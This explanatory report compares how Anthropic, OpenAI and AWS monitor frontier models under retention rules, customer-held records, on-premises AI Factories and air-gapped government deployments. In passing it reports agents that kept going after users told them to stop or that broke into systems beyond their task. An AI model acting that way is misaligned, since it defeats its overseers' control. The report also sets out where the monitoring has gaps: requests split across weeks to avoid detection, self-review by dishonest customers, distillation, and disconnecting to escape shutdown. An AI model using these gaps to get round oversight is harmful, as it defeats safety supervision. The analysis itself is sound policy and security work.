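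A provider that keeps records can count an account's blocked attempts. If it suspended the account after 20 of them, the chance that at least one attempt had already succeeded would be only about 18%. A single block is weak evidence of misuse because honest users set off filters too, but an honest user is unlikely to be blocked 20 times on nearly the same request.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example of a harmful task split into requests that each look like ordinary research, where only the series suggests an attempted cyberattack. A stricter filter on single requests wouldn't solve this, because it would also have to block ordinary research.

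According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic described a real case in September in which an AI agent in an operation against roughly 50 organizations handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, which only someone who has both the instruction and what came after it can detect.

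### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By April 2, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

For Mythos-class models and any later ones that Anthropic considers similarly capable, Anthropic or its cloud partner stores every prompt and output for at least 30 days by default. This applies wherever the customer gets the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three generations of Fable and Mythos, up to version 5.2. Consumer users noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Organizations with zero data retention could keep it only for older models.

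Automated systems search the stored conversations for signs of harm. Anthropic's employees can't read these conversations by default. If the systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, except material that is under safety investigation or that the law requires it to keep. Eligible organizations can add their own encryption keys and get a log of who has looked at their data.

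These are fairly careful terms, and Anthropic also promised not to train its models on the data. But Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a company report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, and OpenAI did not follow.

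### What customers objected to

The loudest complaints came from Amazon Bedrock users. With earlier Claude models, AWS had kept prompts and answers within its own systems, and many firms' lawyers and security staff had approved Claude on that basis. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 had to turn on a setting that sent this data to Anthropic, where employees might review it. AWS introduced the setting with the model, without warning security teams. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been as a neutral party between companies and model developers.

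According to Anthropic's help page, data retained through Bedrock now stays in AWS and data retained through Google's cloud stays with Google, so this part of the arrangement appears to have changed since June. Other objections would apply wherever the data was stored. Rules limit who may see law firms' privileged documents, banks' market-moving information, and drug companies' safety reports. Companies told Anthropic that adding another trusted vendor meant notifying all their customers and rewriting contracts.

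US health privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract, called a business associate agreement, with an outside company that handles patient records for it. A hospital might have one with AWS but not with Anthropic, and at launch it was unclear whether Anthropic would offer one for data that arrived through Bedrock. Anthropic has since published the configurations in which its own agreements cover these models.

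European customers worried about the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can demand data from US companies even if it is stored abroad. In an anonymous Reddit comment quoted by InfoQ, a German user called the rule a deal breaker and expected many other European companies to feel the same. The comment is evidence that the worry existed, but not of how many customers left because of it.

The evidence about a few large companies is better. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says that Nvidia used Fable only for work without sensitive data and did the rest on its own AI system. The drug company Novo Nordisk kept using Claude but banned staff from giving it proprietary data. A large US utility cancelled a planned test of whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure when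 Anthropic wouldn't promise zero data retention that it could never revoke. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on its own disconnected servers.

Some of these fears were about training, which Anthropic had ruled out, so clearer communication might have helped. But the reactions also show that the rule can reduce safety by driving customers away. It improves monitoring only of the customers who stay, while a company that moves its work from Fable to an open model on its own servers goes from 30 days of records to no outside supervision.

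### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after consulting more than 100 customers, eight of them members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Most of the customers consulted were big buyers with security departments, and the design reflects that.

For example, when a programmer at a bank sends Fable 5.2 a request to help maintain the bank's software, classifiers check it immediately, as they would for anyone. Once the model has answered, the system moves the prompt and the answer to the bank's own account at Amazon or Google and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The bank has to keep the records for 30 days. It encrypts them with its own keys, decides which staff may read them, and logs who does.

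Automated monitoring then searches the records. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, makes occasional 15-minute scans. It can read the full conversations, though nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that have gone beyond what their users wanted, for example by breaking into an internal database. If the bank buys Claude through Bedrock or a service that Google manages, the cloud company operates these safeguards and the data never leaves its systems.

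If the software finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the report gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the suspicious conversations. It includes no prompts or answers. The bank's security team uses the numbers to find and read the conversations, then decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but only with this kind of summary information. Abdullahi says the customer reports back to Anthropic after its review, while Metz says the customer can decide how to respond. Neither says whether the customer must report back or how soon.

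This answers most of the bank's confidentiality objection. It answers the European objection less completely, because Amazon and Google are also US companies. Customer-held keys may help more with the European objection than customer-held storage, since a cloud company that can't decrypt a file can't hand over its contents in readable form. Their protection would depend on how the automated monitoring gets access to the keys.

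Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the bank's security team also has to staff the queue of alerts. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the bank pays its cloud company for storage. A large bank can easily absorb this. A 20-person software firm may have nobody to read the alerts, so Anthropic's own review under the 30-day rule could be safer for it. That rule still applies to customers who don't opt out.

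Anthropic opened the system as a public beta on November 23, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested it privately. It works with Anthropic's own service and the Amazon and Google clouds, and the company plans to add Microsoft's. Customers need the company's approval, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the request form doesn't guarantee access.

Until they can move to the new system, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with full zero data retention. The offer covers their own internal business applications but not Mythos, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Some companies that build products on Claude can extend the offer to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. For all these users, Anthropic has for now given up comparing requests with one another, which it described in June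 as necessary for models this capable. The risk may be small, because live classifiers still check each request and the customers had to qualify, but since September the interim terms have left open the gap that the 30-day rule was meant to close.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on August 19, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes it as a way to offer businesses the most advanced models without keeping their data. According to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the rollout began on September 22.

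OpenAI's process resembles Anthropic's. An approved customer with zero data retention sets up storage that it controls, and OpenAI's software compares related requests there. OpenAI says its systems discard the content after analysing it and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse. If the systems find a problem, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity. OpenAI may then act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to share some of them to appeal or explain what it was doing.

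Another version covers content that OpenAI stores itself. In the August preview, only the customer held the keys to this content, so OpenAI's staff could not read it. OpenAI now calls this version Private Retention in its data-control terms, which exclude the content from human review unless the law requires it. After giving written notice, OpenAI may impose Private Retention on a particular customer by making a model ineligible for zero data retention.

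Safety Retention, a much stronger option in the same terms, lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for particular models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must again give the customer written notice in advance. One exception to zero data retention applies to all customers. OpenAI keeps for manual review any images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material.

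| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where records lie | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account | In storage the customer controls, or encrypted at OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or its partner, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, in OpenAI's August description |
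| What automated review covers | Full conversations, across requests | Full conversations, across requests | Full conversations, across related requests |
| What the provider's staff learn | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Summary information about an alert | Category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which may share evidence |
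| Status in late November | In force since June 9 | Public beta, for eligible customers | Rollout since September, for approved customers |

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. That was true of Anthropic's rule in June, but not of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which Anthropic gets little more than OpenAI does. The main remaining difference in the published terms is that OpenAI specifies when it may resume reading a customer's conversations.

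OpenAI is also testing a system called Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that a closed alpha test was under way by November 25. With both systems in place, OpenAI's staff would depend on automated signals at every stage.

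### When the customer reviews itself

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well if the customer is honest and the misuse comes from a dishonest employee or a stolen account. If an employee at the bank uses Fable to look for ways into a competitor's network, the bank's security team knows no such project exists, and it can interview the employee, check other systems and call the police. If a thief has taken over an account, the team can ask the owner whether they made the requests.

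Even an honest firm may do this badly. It may ignore alerts when busy or hesitate to report a senior person. If the insider is on the team that manages the records, the firm needs a second person to check that team's work. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers cannot alter the log of their own access. As described, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leaves audit logging to the customer, and it is unclear from the descriptions whether the monitoring would detect missing records.

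If the firm itself is dishonest, the alert goes to the people who are misusing the model. They hold the records of the conversations, and they can tell Anthropic that the work was an authorized test. Anthropic knows the category of the alert and can ask questions, but it can't check the answers unless the firm hands over the conversations.

In a hypothetical example, 5 of a provider's 1,000 customers are dishonest. In a given month, its monitoring software raises serious alerts for 80% of the dishonest customers and 4% of the honest ones, or about 4 dishonest customers and 40 honest ones. If the provider could read the conversations, it could probably clear most of the 40 quickly. Without them, it has 44 customers with similar alerts, nearly all of whom will offer a plausible explanation.

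A provider that keeps only the alerts could look for firms that set them off repeatedly. If honest firms set off alerts at random, almost none would do so three months in a row, while two or three of the five dishonest firms would. But honest firms don't set off alerts at random. A penetration testing company may set one off every month because its legitimate work looks like an attack, and a dishonest firm would naturally claim to be that kind of company. The summary information is least useful for security firms, which is one reason the identity checks described earlier still matter. Eligibility rules may also keep many dishonest firms out of these arrangements, although neither company's announcement explains what makes a customer eligible.

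Both providers' live classifiers can block a dangerous request regardless of who holds the records. Both can also suspend a customer, and OpenAI says it may use its signals to do so. Anthropic can end the interim arrangement for a customer that misuses it, so its refusal to promise the utility irrevocable terms makes sense. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer it suspects. This is the most direct answer to the dishonest firm, but it covers only later conversations, because OpenAI has no copy of the earlier ones. The firm also gets written notice before the retention starts.

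The providers mostly lose knowledge. If the criminal who attacked at least 17 organizations in 2025 had been a customer under the new system, Anthropic would have known only the category of harm and perhaps the number of alerts. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also doesn't train classifiers on the customer-held data, so a new jailbreak found in a bank's records wouldn't directly improve the filters that protect everyone else unless the bank chose to share it.

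A misuse campaign spread over accounts at several customer companies is also hard to detect, because each company stores records of only part of it. The provider could compare alerts from all of them, but each part would first have to look suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Neither provider's announcement says whether its monitoring can combine information from different customers in any other way.

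The published descriptions leave out several other details an outsider would need to judge the systems. Anthropic says it examines a rolling window of traffic, but Help Net Security points out that the company doesn't say how long the window is and has never explained why 30 days is the right period. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms. The announcements give no figures for how much misuse the monitoring catches, and none of them says what happens if a customer keeps receiving serious alerts and never replies, which is probably when a provider would most need a fixed rule.

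## Claude and OpenAI models in customers' own data centers

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing let business customers hold their own records while the models stay in the cloud. On December 2, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that customers could also run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their own data centers. Until then, according to Infobae, Claude had run only on servers operated by Anthropic or by cloud companies. The new option uses AWS AI Factories, a service in which AWS installs and runs a private section of its cloud in a customer's building.

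### Who supplies the building, the machines and the staff

AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025, a year before it added these models. Amazon compared an AI Factory to a private version of an AWS Region, one of the geographic clusters of data centers from which AWS sells its services. The customer provides floor space, electricity, cooling and a network connection. AWS provides the AI chips (its own Trainium processors or Nvidia's), storage, networking and software, and manages all of it. Clubic (2026) reports that AWS supplies the machines, which fits Amazon's description better than Wheatley's (2026) claim in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers also provide the hardware.

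Some of these installations may be very large. Amazon's 2025 announcement included a site in Saudi Arabia, planned with the Saudi company HUMAIN, that would hold up to 150,000 AI chips.

It is less clear who will do the physical work. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*, written at the 2025 launch, quotes the consultant Larry Carvalho, who said the service needs "boots on the ground" to install and maintain hardware. He added that Amazon has partners who install a similar product, but that some customers would rather Amazon did it. AWS did not answer TechTarget's questions about its capacity. This matters for security because everyone who repairs these machines gets close to the weights, and outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials.

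Customers may also have less contact with the model's developer than they would with hosted access. Amazon advertised AI Factories as a way to use leading models without negotiating separate contracts with their providers. Clubic adds that a customer can share its capacity with trusted partners of its choice, such as the government agencies in a national AI program. AWS knows the buyer, but the buyer picks the other users. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has to approve each site, or whether anyone vets the partners. The cost of an AI Factory will deter casual misusers, but a customer who can afford one may still intend to misuse the models.

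### Which models, and for whom

According to DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026), customers can run Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, while the availability of Claude Fable varies by region. None of the published lists includes Mythos. New Claude models will come to AI Factories as they reach AWS's ordinary Regions. Customers can also set up Claude Code, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office work) and the chat interface to use the on-site models.

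For OpenAI, DonanımHaber mentions GPT models but doesn't name versions. A day earlier, OpenAI and AWS had expanded their partnership on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use both companies' models. Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) reports that Bedrock offers Astra, and that eligible customers can use GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Sol and Luna through Daybreak Blue. It is unclear whether any of these will run in an AI Factory. This matters most for the cyber models, because their weights may contain few trained refusals, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

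Amazon named three interested organizations. Akbank, a large Turkish bank, must follow strict local rules on where it keeps its systems and data. Forlex, a Brazilian legal software company, serves law firms bound by confidentiality. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, told Amazon it was only exploring the service and still weighing its technical feasibility and cost. Wheatley writes that Akbank is already using Claude this way, but DonanımHaber calls the bank a potential user and quotes an Akbank executive on what the system could do for the bank. So probably none of the three had Claude running in its own building on the day of the announcement.

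### One prompt inside the building

Suppose a programmer at a bank in Istanbul asks Claude Code to look for errors in the bank's payment software. Claude Code sends the request over the bank's own network to the copy of Bedrock in the AI Factory. Bedrock has the same interface there as in the cloud, so the bank can probably use the same AWS permissions to control which employees can use each model.

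HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026) describes a diagram published by Anthropic. In the diagram, the prompt, safety checks, answer and any retained data stay inside the customer's data center, while management and updates go through an outside AWS Region.

It is harder to tell what travels back over that outside link. AWS needs to know when a chip has failed and, if it charges by the token, how many tokens the bank has used. Infobae found no prices in Amazon's statement, so even the billing method is uncertain. The most important missing detail for safety is whether an alert crosses the link when a check finds something serious. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends Anthropic the category of an alert but not the conversation. Without a similar message from an AI Factory, Anthropic might never learn of the event.

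Anthropic's 30-day rule, which covers Fable by default, relies on reviewers who can read flagged conversations, but AWS promises that model providers cannot see what happens in an AI Factory. To resolve this conflict, either the customer or software would have to do the reviewing, or Anthropic would have to waive the rule for these sites. It is unclear from the launch coverage which of these applies.

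Older Opus models normally answer the requests that Fable's filters block. An AI Factory would also need those models, or the user would get a refusal.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects data on disks and as it crosses networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to compute with it. During that time, someone with enough control over the machine could read the data from memory. Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it.

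One part of the protection is encrypted memory. The processor encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips and decrypts it when it reads it back, using a key that never leaves the processor. Someone who copied the chips' contents would get only scrambled data.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an administrator from reading data through the processor. Cloud companies usually divide one computer among several customers with a hypervisor, a program that creates separate virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read the data in every virtual machine it manages, so whoever controls the hypervisor can too. Hardware isolation blocks those reads, so the operator can start or stop a virtual machine but can't read its data.

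Neither technique tells a distant company what is running in the isolated space. Anthropic might be willing to have encrypted weights on a bank's premises, for instance, but only if the machine runs approved software before it gets the key. Attestation makes that check possible. As the machine starts, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of software, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip combines the hashes in a register R, one after another:

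R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that the chip joins two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. The chip uses a private key that only it holds to sign this value and a random number that the owner of the weights has just sent. The random number shows that the report is fresh.

The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares R with the value for the approved software. If the two values match, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only the isolated space can open, and the model loads. Otherwise, the weights stay encrypted.

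The same procedure can protect safeguards, but only if the approved software includes the classifiers and the chip measures them. Removing a classifier then changes R, and the machine gets no key. The main weakness of filters on a customer's premises is that the customer may run the model without them, and attestation could make that much harder.

A matching attestation value shows that the machine loaded the approved software, but that software may still have flaws. The owner also has to trust the chip's maker, since a dishonest one could sign false values.

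Every legitimate update changes R, so someone has to approve the new value. If AWS approves it alone, the bank has to trust that AWS hasn't added a way to read the bank's data. If the bank also has to approve it, the bank can delay a patch that Anthropic considers urgent. It is unclear who approves the new value in an AI Factory.

### Nitro v7 and "zero operator access"

AWS builds its version of confidential computing on the Nitro System, which it introduced in 2017. Nitro moves jobs such as storage and networking from a server's main processor to separate cards, adds a security chip, and uses a small hypervisor. Most cloud companies restrict their administrators with passwords, logs and audits. AWS goes further and claims that, with Nitro, no person or system has any way to log in to the underlying servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

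AWS calls this zero operator access. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* extends the idea to Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock, which AWS deliberately built without any technical means for its staff to reach customer data. Model providers cannot reach the data either, because inference runs in a Bedrock-owned account that they cannot enter.

AWS presented Nitro v7 and the on-premises models at the same conference. According to Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, Nitro v7 provides zero operator access for Trainium and Nvidia chips, and Bedrock applies the same policy when it runs a model. UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says Amazon called Nitro v7 one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' premises.

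It is unclear why Anthropic changed its mind. AWSInsider (2024) quoted AWS making nearly the same promise two years earlier, when it said that no Amazon employee could reach data that customers sent to Trainium or to several kinds of Nvidia chip. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) lists bandwidth of up to 1.6 terabits per second for each Nitro v7 card, but speed wouldn't explain the change. Perhaps the new version protects weights better in a building that AWS doesn't control. Amazon told reporters that the service meets Anthropic's security requirements, but the coverage doesn't list them.

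Almost all of this evidence comes from AWS, which has tried to support its claims with formal verification. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a mathematical proof that Nitro's hypervisor behaves as its specification requires. This is much stronger evidence than ordinary testing because it covers every case the specification describes, but it does not cover tampered hardware or omissions in the specification.

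### Guarding the weights from the building's owner

The bank wants to keep its payment software private from AWS and Anthropic, and Anthropic wants to keep the bank from getting its weights. The same hardware may do both, but evidence that it protects the software well doesn't carry over to the weights.

Most of AWS's promises concern the customer's data. Its definition of confidential computing starts with protecting customers from the cloud operator and the cloud's own software, and also covers dividing a customer's work into more trusted and less trusted parts. The second protection is closer to what Anthropic needs, since it can keep some of the customer's own programs and staff out of a sealed section.

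AWS has tools for this, including ways for customers to attest to a system's state and manage cryptographic keys. In the talk *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two AWS product managers presented a feature that uses attestation to protect both models and data on AI chips. It would be surprising if Anthropic had allowed Claude into other companies' buildings without something similar. But the launch coverage doesn't describe how AI Factories protect the weights, who holds the keys to them, or whether machines must pass attestation before loading a model.

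Such protection is generally weaker against someone who has the machine, because they can work on it privately for as long as they like. Shevlane had similar doubts about using tamper-resistant hardware to protect local copies. In its own data centers, AWS controls the doors, guards and cameras as well as the chips. In an AI Factory, the building belongs to the customer, so AWS relies more on the hardware and on the customer's honesty.

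A regulated bank has little reason to steal a model's weights. It already pays to use the model, and by stealing it would risk losing its contract and reputation and probably face a criminal case. A government that owns the data center, or can give orders to the company that does, has a stronger motive and less to fear from a court. Outside thieves could also find a customer's data center easier to break into than one of Amazon's.

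Fable's presence on the list makes theft more serious. If the Fable in AI Factories shares its weights with Mythos, as Fable 5 and 5.2 do, a customer who isn't allowed to use Mythos would still have Mythos's weights in its data center. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku carry less of this risk. That would be a good reason to limit where Fable is available, though the reports give no reason for the regional limits.

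Amazon has a financial reason to guard Claude's weights. It will own 14.7% of Anthropic after Anthropic's stock market listing, according to Clubic, which cites documents filed with the US regulator. But Amazon also earns money from each AI Factory it installs, so it has a reason to accept customers that a more cautious company would turn away.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS can still do

The connection to an AWS Region preserves several of the powers a provider has over a hosted model. But AWS holds most of them, and Anthropic or OpenAI would have to act through AWS.

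| Power | In an AI Factory | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse through training | Works as in the cloud | Nothing, if the weights are the same |
| Filter prompts and answers | Automated checks run in the building | Which classifiers run, and whether they send alerts outside |
| Log requests | Retained data stays in the building | How long it stays and who can decrypt it |
| Compare requests over time | The customer can, if it keeps records | Whether the provider's software also does so |
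| Suspend users | The customer can; AWS probably can | Whether the model's provider can require it |
| Patch or withdraw the model | Updates come through an AWS Region | Whether the customer can delay or refuse them |
| Prevent copying of weights | Depends on Nitro and on physical security | Whether attestation protects the weights |
| Prevent unapproved fine-tuning | Depends on the weights staying sealed | Whether AWS offers approved fine-tuning on site |

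The power to withdraw a model is probably the strongest of these. A US export order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June might require AWS to disable Fable in Istanbul, and since AWS manages the machines, it could presumably do so from outside. Remote shutdown would be useful against a customer who had started misusing the model. It is also a weakness in what Akbank executive Gökhan Gökçay called "sovereign infrastructure", because the bank's data would stay in Turkey but a decision made in Washington could stop the bank from using the model.

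A customer that expected such an order could disconnect its machines. If they need a fresh key from AWS every day, the model would stop within a day, but if they keep a permanent key, it might run until the hardware failed, with old filters and no one outside able to reach it. AWS sells some customers systems with no outside link, and a daily key would be impractical for those. Short-lived keys would be an obvious precaution at connected sites, but it is not known whether AWS uses them.

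### Misuse that nobody outside would see

Suppose an engineer at an energy company has permission to use Claude to maintain the company's control software. He decides to look for a way into a competitor's network. If he asks directly, the model will probably refuse or the checks will block him. So he asks for it in pieces over several weeks, and each piece looks like maintenance work.

On a hosted service, the provider's software could compare his requests and detect the pattern. In the AI Factory, the records are in his employer's building, and neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic can read them. Unless an automated monitor is searching the records, only a colleague who reads them could find the pattern. If the competitor discovers the break-in, it may trace the attack to his employer's network, but the evidence that Claude helped would still be in his employer's records, and the police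 might have to ask a court for them.

The company has ways to catch the dishonest employee. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) describes two products that AWS introduced that week. Bedrock Gateway lets administrators choose which teams may use which model and set a spending limit for each person. Greenlight, still in preview, turns plain-language instructions for AI agents into rules that software checks separately from the model. A company could use Bedrock Gateway to keep the strongest model away from employees who don't need it, and Greenlight to stop an agent from contacting outside networks. It is unclear whether either product works in an AI Factory. The customer also has to set both up, and neither helps much if the dishonest employee is the administrator.

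Agents are a concern even when a customer's employees are honest. AWS and Anthropic also announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock, in which AWS runs agents that can plan, write code and remember what they learned in earlier sessions. Clubic reports that AWS staff can't read the sessions and that Anthropic doesn't receive the data. If such an agent went beyond its task, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face, it would be up to the customer to notice. Unless the customer told Anthropic, the company would also lose a chance to learn from the mistake and correct the next model.

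A customer could also misuse its reserved capacity to copy the model through distillation. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI Factory can produce 10,000 tokens per second and is idle for 12 hours each night. In that time it could generate 432 million tokens of training material for another model. On Anthropic's hosted service, at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, this would cost about $17,300 a night, and the sudden growth in the account's usage would be easy to see. On site, the customer has already paid for the capacity and might pay nothing extra. Fable's classifiers look for distillation and might catch it. The other models' protection against distillation on site is not described, and AWS would notice the volume only if usage figures leave the data center.

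If the customer itself is dishonest, AWS or Anthropic would need a reason to suspect it before threatening to end the service. That reason usually comes from the provider's own monitoring when the model is hosted, but for an AI Factory it would more likely come from a victim, a whistleblower or a government.

Whether this makes misuse more likely overall depends on what the customers would otherwise use. A bank that moves from hosted Claude to an AI Factory gets less outside supervision. But Amazon is aiming at organizations that cannot send their data to a cloud, and UA.News reports TechCrunch's view that the service could attract companies that now run open-weight models on their own hardware. Those companies would switch from a model they can alter to one with filters, updates and an operator who can probably switch it off.

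Customers who don't like the terms also have good alternatives. At the same conference, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that customers can run on their own servers. PCQuest reports that, by Amazon's own figures, Ergo scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on one programming benchmark. Vendors tend to publish comparisons that suit them, but if a downloadable model performs nearly as well, strict monitoring in AI Factories could drive away some of the customers it was meant to supervise.

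## Models on networks cut off from the provider

AWS can update a model in an AI Factory, and probably switch it off, because the installation is linked to an outside Region. Some customers can't accept any such link. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories keep their most sensitive data on networks with no connection to the public internet, and Google Cloud lists financial institutions among the organizations that do the same. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, writes that organizations rely less on outside providers as their data becomes more secret. At the highest levels of secrecy, the whole AI system has to be inside one security boundary.

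On a cut-off network, the customer has to build what a cloud company normally supplies, which according to Galpin-Swan, whose employer DXC sells this kind of work, includes monitoring, identity checks and audits. The provider loses live monitoring, quick patches and the power to suspend an account, so it has to ask if it wants the customer to stop using the model.

Isolation keeps out some people who would misuse the model. A thief with a stolen password can't log in from another country, and nearly everyone who can log in to a classified network has passed a background check. The remaining risks are that insiders misuse the model or that the customer itself uses it for something the provider has forbidden.

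Even when a network is closed to the internet, the provider can still have access through employees with security clearances who work inside it. OpenAI says it has such an arrangement with the US defense department. The department got Anthropic's models on terms that left the company unable to see how anyone used them.

### Three closed models on isolated networks

In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that the machine was running OpenAI's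 o3. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that scientists were using Venado to study how plutonium ages. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement, so the laboratory's model was already one generation old. o3 appears to be the latest model that Los Alamos has publicly said runs on Venado.

Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, which runs in the customer's data center. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), Google made its Gemini models generally available on this version in August 2025. It also offered a preview on a connected version, for which Google manages the hardware. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* reports that the US government has authorized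 the air-gapped cloud for Secret and Top Secret work. Palmer (2025) adds that the defense department has approved it for Secret data. These approvals concern protecting data from outsiders and are not evidence that anyone checks what authorized users ask Gemini to do.

More is public about Claude on classified networks, because Anthropic and the government have argued about it in court. Since March 2025, the defense department has used Claude Gov, a group of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov lacks the commercial Claude's live safeguards, which can sometimes intervene, and has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read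 the scores.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that once the department deploys a model in a classified environment, the company cannot access, alter or disable it. This is one party's account, but the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door, and the government has dropped its claim to the contrary.

| Deployment | Where the weights are | Who can read the logs | How updates arrive |
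|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on Venado | On the laboratory's supercomputer | Not public | Not public |
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped cloud | On disconnected machines in the customer's data center | Not public; Google would need the customer's help | Not public; with no link, someone has to bring them in |
| Claude Gov | On partner companies' platforms | Not Anthropic; which officials can is not public | The government tests and approves each model before deployment |

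The table shows where the weights are but not whether the customer can copy them. It is unclear whether any of the three sites uses confidential computing to prevent its own administrators from accessing the weights.

### The dispute over Claude's permitted uses

Anthropic's contract terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these two limits were in force, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

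In the fall of 2025, the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department now wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two above. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. He also argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans.

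Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he formalized on March 3 under two laws.

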